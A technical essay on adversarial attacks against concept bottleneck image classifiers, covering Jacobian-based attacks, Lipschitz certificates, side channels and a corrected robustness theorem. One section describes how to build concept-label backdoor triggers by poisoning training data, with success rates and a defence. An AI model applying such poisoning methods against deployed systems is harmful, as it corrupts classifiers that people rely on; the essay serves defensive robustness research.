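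The smallest concept change that reaches the boundary between A and B was (−0.24, −0.32), with length 0.4. To produce it, the attacker must change the pixels by (−0.24, −3.2), with length 3.21. This is close to the upper limit of 0.4 / 0.1 = 4 because most of the concept change falls on the concept that barely responds to the pixels.

An attacker who only wants the label B would change the pixels in the direction that reduces A's lead fastest. In terms of pixels, that lead is 3x₁ + 0.4x₂ − 2.5. The weights (3, 0.4) have length 3.03, so a pixel change of length 2.0 / 3.03 = 0.66 in that direction reduces the lead from 2.0 to zero.

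| Attack | Pixel change | Length in pixels | Concept change | Length in concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest in the concept layer | (−0.24, −3.2) | 3.21 | (−0.24, −0.32) | 0.40 |
| Shortest in pixels | (−0.655, −0.087) | 0.66 | (−0.655, −0.009) | 0.66 |

Both attacks produce a tie, but the shortest pixel attack moves the concepts more than 1.5 times as far as the other attack while changing the pixels about a fifth as much.

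Let v = w_y − w_t and let m be the lead of y over t. The shortest concept attack moves the concept scores in the direction −v. The shortest pixel attack has length m / ‖Jᵀv‖ and moves them in the direction −JJᵀv, which gives more weight to the concepts that h changes easily. The two directions are the same only when JJᵀv is a multiple of v, for example when h is equally sensitive in every direction of the concept layer.

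The nearest class in the concept layer can differ from the nearest class in pixels. Suppose we add a class D, over which A leads by 5 × (second score) − 1.5. At the scores (0.7, 0.6) that lead is 1.5, so D's boundary is 0.3 away in the concept layer, closer than B's. In pixels, D's boundary is 3.0 away, compared with 0.66 for B's. The concept radius ρ would then be the distance to D, which a pixel attacker has no reason to choose over B.

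### Concept changes that no image produces

When J does not have full row rank, some concept changes are impossible, at least to first order, however many pixels the attacker alters. The pseudoinverse then gives the perturbation whose first-order effect is closest to the wanted δc, so the attacker has to run the new image through h and check the scores.

Some models build in limits on which concept changes are possible. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) describes a network that outputs probabilities for the values of each attribute. If "beak shape" has the values "curved" and "straight", their probabilities sum to one, so raising the first by 0.3 must lower the second by 0.3. If a model treated the 28 questions in CUB this way, its 312 scores could move in at most 284 independent directions.

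Ordinary concept bottleneck models have a separate sigmoid for each concept, so they can predict that a bird's beak is both curved and straight. Sinha and Zhang list the assumption that concepts are independent among the weaknesses of these models. Training still ties the scores together, because some attributes nearly always occur together in the data. Moving the scores against this pattern is usually possible but takes a larger pixel change. Suppose two concepts have the Jacobian rows (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). Raising both scores by 0.1 takes a pixel change of length 0.1, while raising one and lowering the other by 0.1 takes a change of length 1.

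CUB's voted labels could restrict the scores much further. If h only estimated the species and filled in its typical attributes, every score vector would be a weighted average of the species' label vectors. With 15 species, as in Sridhar's experiment, the scores could then move in at most 14 independent directions out of 312. Real networks don't work exactly this way, but Saralajew and colleagues found that wing scores depended mostly on the bird's head, which suggests that they partly do.

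However, an attack on the pixels may still produce contradictory combinations. In *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) attached linear concept detectors to the hidden layers of trained image classifiers and wrote rules such as "red and octagonal implies stop sign". They gave each rule a graded truth value, in which "and" takes the smaller of two scores, and used its gradient to change the pixels so that the rule became false. On handwritten digits and traffic signs, the resulting images broke the rules significantly more than images from an attack on the label alone. But the perturbation bound was large, at 0.3, and these classifiers have no bottleneck, so their labels and concepts can contradict each other more easily than in a model whose label depends on the concepts.

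The width of the layer before the concepts also limits which concept changes are possible. *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck* (2023) shows that when a linear layer has more sigmoid outputs than input features, some combinations of "present" and "absent" cannot occur for any input. With two features and three outputs whose boundaries pass through the origin, three lines cut the plane into six sectors, so only six of the eight combinations can occur. Sridhar's model computes 312 concepts from 512 features, so the layer's width alone doesn't rule out any combination. If a vision-language model scores 1,000 phrases from an embedding of 512 numbers, those scores can change in at most 512 independent directions.

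The main problem with a saturated sigmoid is that linear estimates overstate how much the logit must change. The slope of the sigmoid at a score c is c(1 − c), which is only about 0.0025 at a logit of 6. A linear estimate made at that point predicts that lowering the score from 0.998 to 0.5 takes a logit change of about 200, when the true figure is 6. Attackers can avoid this error by converting the target scores to logits and linearising the logits instead. Only scores of exactly 0 or 1 are unreachable, since they would need an infinite logit. A person correcting a concept by hand can enter a 1 that no image produces, although an image can get close enough to have the same effect on the label.

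Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1, which would cap the second score in the toy map at 0.1 and make even the starting scores (0.7, 0.6) impossible. Image files also store only 256 levels per value. The earlier lower limit for changing the crow's size score was a perturbation of length 0.025. Spread evenly over 268,203 values, it would change each by about 0.00005, and saving the image would round these changes away. A perturbation of that length would remain after rounding only if it were concentrated in 40 values or fewer, each changed by one full step.

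### Searching for the pixels

One practical method is to linearise h repeatedly. The attacker computes the Jacobian J, which takes one backward pass per concept, and multiplies the desired concept change by the pseudoinverse of J. The attacker then adds the result to the image and clips it to the permitted range. The concept scores will miss the target because h is not linear, so the attacker recomputes J at the new image and repeats.

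The more common route skips J and searches over the pixels for an image whose scores come closest to a target vector c*, usually within a size limit ε:

minimise ‖h(x + δx) − c*‖² subject to ‖δx‖ ≤ ε.

The gradient of this distance needs only one backward pass per step, whatever the number of concepts, but it favours concepts that respond strongly to pixel changes. Suppose each step in the toy map adds Jᵀ times the remaining concept error to the pixels, with the target at (0.46, 0.28). The first score reaches its target in one step. The error in the second shrinks by 1% per step, so 37% of it remains after a hundred steps. A search that stops early or reaches the limit ε therefore makes the part of the requested concept change that needs small pixel changes and leaves out the part that needs large ones.

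Researchers were matching internal representations this way before concept bottleneck models were named. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) credits Tatu and colleagues with showing that added noise can make any two images look nearly identical to SIFT, a hand-designed description of image patches. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (2015), Sabour, Cao and colleagues then did the same to neural networks, changing a source photograph imperceptibly until its internal representation resembled that of an unrelated guide photograph.

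Sabour and colleagues limited the change in each pixel value to 10 out of 255 and targeted a 4,096-unit layer near the end of the network. Over 100 random pairs of source and guide images, the network never gave the altered image the source's label, and it gave the guide's label in 95% of cases. The search reduced the distance between the two images' representations at that layer by 88% on average. It worked about as well on a network with random orthogonal weights, which suggests that the attack depends more on the structure of such networks than on what they have learned.

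They also tested linearisation by computing J once at the source photograph and optimising over the linear approximation. The resulting images never got closer than 80% of the original distance, whereas the full search got to 50% or less for most layers. Replacing one photograph's whole representation with another's is a far larger move than changing a concept score by 0.1, so this result is only weak evidence against linearising for small concept changes. But it shows that a single Jacobian can greatly overstate the pixel change needed for a large change in representation.

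These searches may not succeed on concept layers. A concept layer has far fewer numbers to match, but Sabour and colleagues found no simple relation between a layer's size and how closely they could match it. Their method also worked poorly on some low-resolution images and handwritten digits, and on a network fine-tuned on photographs sorted by style. On that network, the search often stopped well short of the guide at the 4,096-number layer, although it succeeded on the class scores. Bird models are also fine-tuned on a narrow set of photographs, so the search might fall short on them too.

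*LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) follows the gradient of the same Euclidean distance, but the target can be any vector, including one that doesn't come from an image. A concept attack needs this because the attacker has usually computed the scores in c + δc rather than observed them.

The image generator that Zhang and colleagues used creates a new picture instead of finding the smallest change to an existing photograph, so it does not solve the attacker's problem. The classifier may also give the new picture quite different concept scores from the ones requested. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not replace tests with pixel perturbations.

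### Changing concepts without changing pixels

None of this limits someone who corrects concept scores by hand. For them, the relevant distance is the concept radius ρ. Someone who can alter the training data has a different kind of access.

*Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) studies a backdoor attack on concept labels. A backdoor is a hidden rule, planted during training, that makes a model give a chosen label whenever a trigger is present. In the usual image version, the attacker adds a small patch to some training images and later to a test image. Lai and colleagues instead use a pattern of concept values as the trigger and leave the images unchanged.

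The attacker chooses a target class and fits a simple classifier to find the concepts least predictive of it, since changes to those should attract little notice. The trigger sets these concepts to 1 if most concept labels in the dataset are 0, and to 0 if most are 1. The attacker inserts the trigger into the concept labels of a small share of images from other classes and relabels those images as the target class. A stronger version builds the trigger one concept at a time, each time picking the concept and value most strongly associated with the target class.

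On CUB, with 116 concepts, a 20-concept trigger and 5% of the training images poisoned, the basic attack succeeded 36% of the time and the stronger one 88%. Accuracy on clean images fell only from 80.7% to between 78% and 79%. Three computer vision experts tried to identify the poisoned concept vectors in a set where half were poisoned. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of poisoned vectors they caught with the share of their picks that were correct, were 0.67, 0.34 and 0.06. Labeling every vector as poisoned would also have scored 0.67.

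Lai and colleagues measured these success rates with direct access to the concept layer. They computed each test image's concept scores, overwrote 20 of them with the trigger and passed the result to g. They acknowledge that a real attacker could supply only an image, and they pose a new problem of finding an image that produces the trigger. They would judge success by how often the trigger appears and how similar the new image is to the original. This is the reachability problem again, but the backdoor makes it harder in one respect, because the poisoned training images look normal and so there is no patch to add to a test image.

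The trigger also requires a large change in the concept layer. Turning 20 scores from 0 to 1 moves the concept vector by √20 ≈ 4.5, about ten times the 0.46 that Sridhar reports for flipping a label in a different, undefended bird model. If the 20 include several answers to the same question, such as two belly colours, the pattern may also conflict with what h has learned. An attacker who could move the scores that far through the pixels would probably not need a backdoor.

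*Guarding the Gate* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence called ConceptGuard, which groups the concepts by the similarity of their names, trains a separate classifier on each group and takes a majority vote. A trigger of size s can affect at most s groups, so it can move at most s votes from the winning class to a rival. The label is therefore safe as long as s is at most half the winner's lead in votes.

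With the four groups used for CUB, the largest possible lead is four votes, so the guarantee covers triggers of at most two concepts, while the tested triggers had 20. The argument also doesn't cover the false class labels on the poisoned images, which every group's classifier still trains on.

The measured protection was much better than the guarantee. On CUB, success fell from 45% to 12% for the basic attack and from 90% to 17% for the stronger one, while accuracy on clean images stayed at about 79%. But the protection varied erratically with the number of groups. On a dataset of animal photographs, the stronger attack's success fell from 64% to 9% with six groups but rose to 68% with five.

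## What the Lipschitz bound proves and does not prove

The Jacobian and the pixel searches show how much the pixels of one image must change to produce one concept change. A defender needs a bound that holds against every attack, including untried ones, and the Lipschitz constant L gives one with very little calculation. Two useful statements follow almost directly from the definition of L, but Sridhar also draws two conclusions that do not follow.

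### Two statements and their proofs

Proposition 1 in Sridhar's paper sets a minimum cost for any given concept change. Suppose a pixel perturbation δx changes the scores of an image x by exactly δc. Then δc = h(x + δx) − h(x), and the definition of L gives

‖δc‖ = ‖h(x + δx) − h(x)‖ ≤ L‖δx‖.

Dividing by L gives

‖δx‖ ≥ ‖δc‖ / L.

This holds for every δx that produces the change, so it holds for the shortest one.

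The label guarantee covers all pixel perturbations at once. Let ρ be the concept radius of x, and take any δx shorter than ρ/L. Then

‖h(x + δx) − h(x)‖ ≤ L‖δx‖ < L × (ρ/L) = ρ.

The concept scores move less than the distance to the nearest point where the label changes. The label depends on the image only through these scores, so it stays the same.

Khalid and Paaßen prove this in *Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training* (2026) for classifiers that compute an embedding of the image and pick the class of the nearest prototype, a representative point learned for each class. They describe their theorem as "somewhat trivial". Zeng, Su and Huang had already proved it in *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* (2021) for a network split into an encoder and a classifier. Their theorem defines L as the classifier's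 Lipschitz constant, but the proof requires the encoder's.

Zeng and colleagues also show how to get ρ when g is not linear. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the encoder's output many times and take the most common label. From the share of noisy copies that receive each label, they compute a radius within which the most common label cannot change, at a chosen confidence level. If that label gets 90% and the runner-up 10%, the radius is 1.28σ. Their encoder has L = 1 by construction, so the same radius applies to the pixels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, adding noise to the encoder's output instead of the pixels cut the average time to certify an image from about 12 seconds to about 8.

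Neither proof requires an invertible h or a linear g, but both require the true L or an upper bound on it. Brau and colleagues warn that an underestimate of L makes ρ/L too large and the certificate false. Sridhar argues that deep networks with bounded activations and finite weights have some finite L. That is enough for the proofs, but computing a radius requires a numerical value.

Khalid and Paaßen need the inequality only between x and other images, not between every pair of images. If it holds with a constant L_R only for images within a distance R of x, the label is still safe within the smaller of R and ρ/L_R. For example, if ρ is 0.1 and the constant is 5 over all images but 0.2 within a distance of 1 from x, using the local constant raises the guaranteed radius from 0.02 to 0.5.

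Hein and Andriushchenko explain that a local Lipschitz bound can be much smaller than the global one because an ideal robust classifier would be nearly constant over wide regions and change sharply between them. Its global constant would therefore describe only the narrow transition zones. In their experiments, the local bounds were up to 8 times smaller than the global ones.

### How loose the guarantee is

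The toy map h(x) = (x₁, 0.1·x₂) has L = 1, so the concept radius of 0.40 in the running example guarantees a pixel radius of at least 0.40. The true pixel radius is 0.66, so a perturbation of length 0.5 cannot change the label, although the bound does not guarantee this.

The gap arises because L depends on the pixel direction to which h responds most strongly, while ρ depends on the concept direction in which the boundary is nearest. Here h responds most strongly along the first concept, but the direction to the boundary, (3, 4), points more along the second. The guarantee would be exact if the two directions matched.

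The largest pixel radius that ρ and L alone can guarantee is ρ/L. The map h(x) = (x₁, x₂) also has L = 1. With the same scores and the same g, it has the same ρ, and its pixel radius is exactly 0.40. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) proves that the usual certificate, which divides the margin between class scores by a multiple of L, is likewise tight if only the network's Lipschitz property is known. A larger guarantee therefore requires more information about h, such as its Jacobian.

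### A larger concept change can cost less

Sridhar's Theorem 1 compares two concept changes, with δc₂ longer than δc₁. It states that their cheapest pixel perturbations satisfy

‖δx₂‖ − ‖δx₁‖ ≥ (‖δc₂‖ − ‖δc₁‖) / L,

provided that the Jacobian of h has full rank. If this were true, an attacker who had to move the concepts further would always pay more in pixels. Sridhar gives no proof, and the statement is false.

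The toy map has a full-rank Jacobian and L = 1. The concept change (0, 1) requires a pixel change of 10, and the longer concept change (2, 0) requires a pixel change of 2. According to the theorem, the pixel change for (2, 0) should be at least 1 larger than the one for (0, 1), but it is 8 smaller.

The failure occurs even when scores stay between 0 and 1. From the scores (0.7, 0.6), raising the second by 0.1 requires a pixel change of 1, while raising the first by 0.2 requires a pixel change of 0.2. The two attacks on the running example are another counterexample, since the one that moves the concepts less requires a pixel change almost five times as large.

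Proposition 1 does not imply the theorem, because the difference between two lower bounds does not bound the difference between the true values. The proposition shows that the concept change (0, 1) requires an input perturbation of size at least 1, and that (2, 0) requires one of size at least 2, but (0, 1) may require a perturbation far larger than 1.

Sridhar's inequality holds for a linear h when the two concept changes point in the same direction, because doubling a concept change then doubles the smallest pixel change that produces it. With a nonlinear h and two or more concepts, the inequality can fail even for changes in the same direction. As the concept change grows, the nearest image that produces it can follow a curve that bends back towards the original photograph.

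### The version that holds

A correct theorem has to compare lengths of concept change, whatever their direction. Define R(r) as the length of the shortest pixel perturbation that moves the concept scores by at least r. For any r₂ greater than r₁,

R(r₂) − R(r₁) ≥ (r₂ − r₁) / L.

If no perturbation of x changes the concept scores by at least r₂, the minimum perturbation size is infinite and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, let δx be the shortest perturbation that does. For s from 0 to 1, let D(s) be the distance between the concept scores at x and those at x + s·δx.

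D starts at 0 and ends at r₂ or more. Since h is continuous, D equals r₁ at some point s* on the way. The path up to that point is a perturbation of length s*‖δx‖ that moves the concepts by r₁, so

s*‖δx‖ ≥ R(r₁).

On the rest of the path, the distance from the starting scores grows from r₁ to at least r₂. By the triangle inequality, the scores themselves must move by at least r₂ − r₁ between s* and the end. The definition of L then gives

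L(1 − s*)‖δx‖ ≥ r₂ − r₁.

Dividing this by L and adding it to the previous inequality gives

‖δx‖ ≥ R(r₁) + (r₂ − r₁)/L,

and ‖δx‖ is R(r₂), which completes the proof.

The argument does not need a full-rank Jacobian. It also holds when pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, because every point on a straight line between two valid images is a valid image. Setting r₁ to zero recovers R(r) ≥ r/L. In the toy map R(r) = r, so R(2) − R(1) is exactly 1. The concept change (0, 1), which needs a large pixel change, no longer matters because (1, 0) moves the concepts by 1 with the smallest pixel change.

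### Greater robustness in the concepts can mean less in the pixels

The corrected theorem is weaker than the one Sridhar wanted. Changing the label requires moving the concepts by at least ρ, so the pixel radius is at least R(ρ), which grows with ρ. But the pixel radius can be well above R(ρ), and it need not grow when ρ does.

For the toy map and the scores (0.7, 0.6), a g that assigns label A whenever the second score is above 0.5 has a concept radius of 0.1 and a pixel radius of 1.0. A g that assigns label A whenever the first score is above 0.1 has a concept radius and a pixel radius of 0.6. The second g has six times the concept radius of the first, but its pixel radius is 40% smaller.

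Sridhar claims that raising concept robustness by a factor α "increases input-level robustness by at least α/L". In the example, α is 6 and L is 1, so the pixel radius should have grown by 6 if α/L is an amount to add, or six-fold if it is a factor, but the radius fell. The claim also misstates the guarantee. With L fixed, the guaranteed radius goes from ρ/L to αρ/L, so it is multiplied by α regardless of L, and the increase is (α − 1)ρ/L.

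L may not stay fixed either, because Sridhar's defence trains h and g together, and h can become more sensitive to the pixels while the concept radius grows. The paper reports no value of L for any model, so readers cannot convert its gains in the concept layer into a pixel radius, even a guaranteed one.

### Only the ratio of ρ to L has meaning

If we multiply every concept score by 100 and have g first divide its inputs by 100, every image keeps its label and every adversarial example still works. Both ρ and L become 100 times larger, so an average concept radius of 0.46 becomes 46, but ρ/L is unchanged.

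Zeng and colleagues use the same reasoning to argue that giving the encoder a larger L has no benefit. Any h with constant L equals L times a map with constant 1, so one can move the scaling outside the network without changing the radius.

Sigmoid scores cannot grow to 100, but a network could shrink their range by outputting 0.5 + 0.2(c − 0.5) in place of each score c. All its scores would then lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and rounding at 0.5 would give the same yes-or-no concepts. With g adjusted to match, ρ and L would both fall to a fifth of their original size. Sridhar's attackability score, which is essentially 1/ρ, would rise five-fold, although the model would be no easier to attack.

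Margins between class scores have the same weakness. Brau and colleagues show a standard ResNet-56 that classifies a CIFAR-10 image with a margin of 10.2, but the margin falls to zero within a pixel distance of about 0.07. For a network with L = 1, the same image has a certified radius of about 0.24.

The ratio stays the same only when all the concepts are scaled by the same factor. Multiplying just the second score of the toy map by 10 turns h into (x₁, x₂), with L still 1. Keeping the same labels requires dividing g's weight on that score by 10, so the weight difference changes from (3, 4) to (3, 0.4). The concept radius becomes 2.0 / 3.03 = 0.66, and the guarantee now equals the true pixel radius.

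The sigmoid also compresses large logits much more than small ones. Suppose a model with a single concept assigns label A when the concept's logit is above 0, which means a score above 0.5. At a logit of 6, with L = 8 for the logits, the guaranteed pixel radius is 6/8 = 0.75. For the scores, L is at most 2 and the distance to the boundary is 0.498, so the guaranteed radius is only about 0.25. Both guarantees are valid for the same classifier, so a defender can compute both and use the larger.

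CBM-Suite, for example, rescales each concept separately to have a standard deviation of one. The rescaling makes no difference to an attacker if g compensates for it, but it can still raise or lower the radius that ρ/L certifies.

### Side channels break the label guarantee

The label guarantee requires the label to be a function of the concept scores alone. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) describes all models with a side channel with a single scheme in which the label depends on the concepts and on other values z that the network computes from the image.

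The guarantee fails if we add a third pixel x₃ = 0.5 to the toy example and a side-channel unit z = 20(x₃ − 0.5) that g adds to A's lead. The concept scores do not depend on x₃. At the original image z is 0, so A still leads by 2.0 and ρ/L is still 0.40. Lowering x₃ by 0.1, a quarter of that supposedly safe radius, makes z equal to −2 and produces a tie. Proposition 1 remains true, but it limits only concept changes, and this attack makes none.

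A defender can repair the guarantee by treating z as part of the layer. The map from pixels to all three inputs of g has L = 20, and the distance to the boundary in the space of those inputs is 2.0 / √26 = 0.39. The guaranteed pixel radius is therefore 0.39 / 20 ≈ 0.02. This radius is valid but tiny, and part of the distance no longer corresponds to any concept a person could name.

A better repair is available if no image can make the side channel reduce A's lead m by more than B. An attacker must then remove at least m − B of the lead through the concepts, so for a linear g with two classes the label is safe within a radius of (m − B) / (L‖w_A − w_B‖). If B were 0.5 in the example, the guaranteed radius would be 1.5 / 5 = 0.30. This works only when B is smaller than m.

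Debot and Marra's experiments suggest that ordinary training does not keep z's influence on the label small. They define a bottleneck mode, which replaces z with a value that does not depend on the image, and measure how often a model still predicts the same label. Agreement was low for models trained only for accuracy, even on a task of adding two handwritten digits, where the concepts were sufficient and some of the models could have computed the answer from them.

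Penalising disagreement between the two predictions during training reduced reliance on the side channel. In a model with a linear g that predicted whether a face looked young, the large weights moved from side-channel units to named concepts, and accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%. But even 100% agreement on ordinary images does not restore the guarantee, because an attacker can choose images on which the two predictions differ. The guarantee holds again if the final prediction uses the bottleneck mode, because the label then depends on the image only through the concepts.

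*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) tests a newer kind of side channel on deliberately short concept lists, using 22 of the 112 bird concepts and 9 of the 85 concepts in an animal dataset. The model adds 20 residual units and models the concept and residual logits with one joint Gaussian. When a person corrects a concept, the residual units correlated with it also shift, so corrections have more effect on the label. An attacker can still change pixels in a way that alters the residual units but not the concepts, because the network uses the image to compute the concept means and the residual means separately.

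### Bounding the lead directly

A defender who cares only about the label can skip the concept layer altogether. Write m_t(x) for the lead of the predicted class y over class t as a function of the image, and L_t for the Lipschitz constant of that function. The lead cannot reach zero within a distance m_t / L_t, so the label is safe within

min over t ≠ y of m_t / L_t.

*Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues, 2023) uses this bound to train classifiers. Hein and Andriushchenko's guarantee is a local version of the bound.

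With a linear g, this radius is never smaller than ρ/L. Let v_t = w_y − w_t. For any two images,

|m_t(x) − m_t(x′)| = |v_t·(h(x) − h(x′))| ≤ ‖v_t‖ × L × ‖x − x′‖,

so L_t is at most ‖v_t‖L. It follows that m_t / L_t is at least m_t / (‖v_t‖L), and the smallest value of that expression over all classes t is ρ/L.

The direct bound also remains valid with a side channel, because it makes no assumption about how the image influences the lead. For the toy example, with the side channel z = 20(x₃ − 0.5) in the right-hand column, the results are:

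| Calculation | No side channel | With side channel |
|---|---|---|
| ρ/L from the concept scores | 0.40 | 0.40 (false) |
| ρ/L from everything g receives | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Lead divided by its own Lipschitz constant | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| True pixel radius | 0.66 | 0.10 |

The direct bound is exact here because the whole model is linear. The improvement over ρ/L can be much larger than in this example. For the g that uses only the second score, ρ/L guarantees 0.1, while the direct bound guarantees 1.0, the true value.

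With a nonlinear g, the direct bound can guarantee a smaller radius. Suppose the label depends on one score, and the lead stays near 1 until just before the boundary, where it drops with a slope of 100. If the boundary is 0.5 away and h has L = 1, the concept radius guarantees 0.5, while dividing the lead by its steepest slope gives 0.01. Computed values of L_t are also upper limits, some looser than others, so which bound is larger can change in practice even when g is linear. A defender can again keep the larger result.

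The concept-based bound also limits attacks on the explanation, which the direct bound on the lead does not. Proposition 1 limits how far the concept scores can move, whether or not the label changes. If a skin-lesion model scores "irregular border" at 0.9, an attacker who wants to push that score below 0.5 needs a pixel perturbation of at least 0.4/L, even if the diagnosis stays the same.

### What value of L would be small enough

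Attacks that limit the change to each pixel value often use a limit of 8/255. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If every one of them changes by 8/255, the Euclidean length is

√150,528 × 8/255 = 12.2.

*Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024) makes the same conversion for 32-by-32-pixel images and gets 1.74. The same limit per pixel value therefore allows a perturbation seven times as long on the larger image.

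To rule out every such perturbation through the label guarantee, ρ/L must exceed 12.2. With ρ = 0.46, the average that Sridhar reports for an undefended bird model, L must be below 0.46 / 12.2 = 0.038. Smaller limits require less:

| Largest change per value | Largest Euclidean length | L must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 1.5 | 0.30 |
| 2/255 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| 4/255 | 6.1 | 0.076 |
| 8/255 | 12.2 | 0.038 |

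These limits apply to an image whose concept radius is 0.46. Images closer to a boundary need a smaller L.

The conversion is also pessimistic. A Euclidean ball of radius 12.2 contains every image in which no value changes by more than 8/255, but also images with drastic changes to a small region. Suppose h is linear and responds to only one direction in pixel space, spread equally over 1,000 of the values. The most effective change within the limit then shifts each of those values by 8/255, which gives a perturbation of length 0.99. A concept radius of 0.46 rules out this attack for any L below 0.46, a requirement twelve times looser than 0.038.

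A defender can avoid the loss by measuring pixel changes with the maximum norm from the start. The concepts must then never move more than 0.46 / (8/255) = 14.7 times as far as the most-changed pixel value. An L below 0.038 ensures this, but a network with a larger L may also meet the requirement. Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem also covers the maximum norm, with the sum of the gradient's absolute entries replacing its Euclidean length.

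L depends on the scale of the pixels as well as the scale of the concepts. Storing pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 makes L 255 times smaller and every pixel distance 255 times larger. Many image networks also first divide each colour channel by its standard deviation, typically about 0.225 on the 0-to-1 scale. An L computed after that step must be multiplied by about 4.4 to apply to the original pixels.

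*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds networks of one to two billion parameters with L = 1 by design and certifies their predictions on ImageNet. At a Euclidean radius of 1, these networks raise the share of images that are both correctly classified and certified by up to 8 percentage points over earlier networks of this kind. That radius is far smaller than the length of 12.2. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image, a perturbation of length 1 changes each color value by only 0.0026, less than one step of the 256 levels on a screen.

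Rescaling the concept scores to lower L would not help. Dividing the scores of a network with L = 1 by 26 lowers L to 0.038, but it also shrinks a concept radius of 0.46 to about 0.018, so the guaranteed pixel radius stays the same. The network has to become less sensitive to pixels while keeping the species as far apart in the concept layer as before. Even an image with a concept radius of 8.8, the upper limit on the mean radius for 312 concepts, needs L below 0.72 for a guaranteed pixel radius of 12.2.

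## Estimating and reducing the Lipschitz constant

To withstand every change of up to 8/255 per pixel value, an image with a concept radius of 0.46 needs L below 0.038. It is hard to check whether a real network meets this target, because computing L exactly is NP-hard. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) report in their survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, even a good approximation cannot be computed efficiently in general. In practice, people compute an upper and a lower bound on L, and only the upper bound can support a certificate.

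### Bounds from above

A network is a composition of simple maps, and its Lipschitz constant is at most the product of their constants. The constant of a linear layer, including a convolution, is its largest singular value, also called its spectral norm. A ReLU has a constant of 1. A residual block, which adds a layer's output to its own input, has a constant of at most 1 plus that of the added layer. Average pooling over S positions has a constant of 1/√S, which *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) uses for the part of a network after its concepts.

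Sridhar's bird model puts a linear layer and a sigmoid on top of ResNet-18, which has eight residual blocks. If every learned layer had a constant of 1, each block would contribute a factor of 2, because it adds its input to its output. The eight blocks would then contribute 2⁸ = 256, the final pooling over 49 positions 1/7, and the sigmoid 1/4. With everything else at 1, the bound is about 9, some 240 times the target of 0.038. Ordinary training doesn't hold the constants down to 1, so the bound for a trained model could be far higher.

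The product of the layers' spectral norms is often much larger than the Lipschitz constant L. Suppose one layer multiplies two numbers by 2 and 0.1, a ReLU follows, and a second layer multiplies them by 0.1 and 2. Each layer has a spectral norm of 2, so the product is 4. But a change in either input number changes its output by at most 0.2 times as much, so L is 0.2. The product would be exact only if both layers stretched the same direction most.

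The bound gets looser with depth. Luo and colleagues quote a result for very wide layers whose main directions are random and independent, where each junction between layers keeps only about 1/π of the product. Over 18 layers, that would make the product about 280 million times too large. Trained layers are not independent, so this figure does not describe trained networks.

Tighter methods treat several layers together. LipSDP (2019) uses the fact that a ReLU's slope always lies between 0 and 1, and solves an optimisation problem to find the smallest constant this guarantees. On the two-layer example, it returns exactly 0.2. However, the optimisation uses a matrix with a row for every neuron, which makes it impractical for image networks with millions of neurons. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) reduces the computation by going through the network one layer at a time.

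Even the simple product of the layers' spectral norms can be underestimated, which makes the certified radius too large. The usual way to find a spectral norm is power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector lines up with the direction the matrix stretches most. Brau and colleagues point out that this approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives too small a constant. An underestimate of 2% in each of 20 layers inflates the certified radius by about half. Gram iteration avoids this problem because it approaches the true value from above.

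### Bounds from below

L is at least as large as the largest singular value of the Jacobian J at any image. It is also at least the distance between any two images' concept scores divided by the distance between the images in pixel space. A successful attack therefore gives a lower bound on L. If a pixel perturbation of length d changes the label of an image with concept radius ρ, and the model has no side channel, then L is at least ρ/d.

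Brau and colleagues plotted the margin of an ordinary ResNet-56 on one image. It fell from 10.2 to zero within a pixel distance of about 0.07, an average slope of about 146. A margin can change at most √2 times as fast as the list of class scores, so L for those scores is at least about 103. Spread evenly over the image, a perturbation of length 0.07 would change each value by about a third of the smallest step a screen can show. One image gives only a lower limit on L, and this limit for class scores does not carry over to concept scores on a different scale. Brau and colleagues credit the earlier finding that ordinary image networks have large constants to Szegedy and colleagues, who bounded the layers of 2014 image classifiers and found the bounds particularly large.

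Some methods estimate L. CLEVER, from 2018, samples gradient lengths around an image and fits a statistical distribution to the largest ones to estimate the true maximum. This estimate can be too low, in which case a certificate that uses it may be false.

In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call numerical bounds for standard pretrained networks vacuous and instead estimate L near each input from slightly perturbed copies. Their detector rejects an input when its margin is so small that an attacker might just have pushed it across the boundary. On a standard VGG16 network for CIFAR-10, it rejected every adversarial example they tried with a perturbation within the permitted size, but the estimate of L was large enough to prove the rejection for only 62% to 82% of them. With perturbations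 of length up to 0.5, one version also rejected 93.6% of unaltered images, since the network's margins on them were mostly too small to rule out an attack.

### What a saturated sigmoid hides

The sigmoid at the end of h multiplies the Lipschitz constant by at most 1/4. Luo and colleagues correct earlier work that used a factor of 1, which would make a computed certificate four times smaller than necessary.

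The sigmoid's slope is 1/4 at a score of 0.5 but much lower near 0 and 1, where the concept loss pushes scores. Most concepts on most photographs may therefore have scores where the sigmoid is nearly flat. The Jacobian is then small, and a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant that uses only such images will make h look insensitive.

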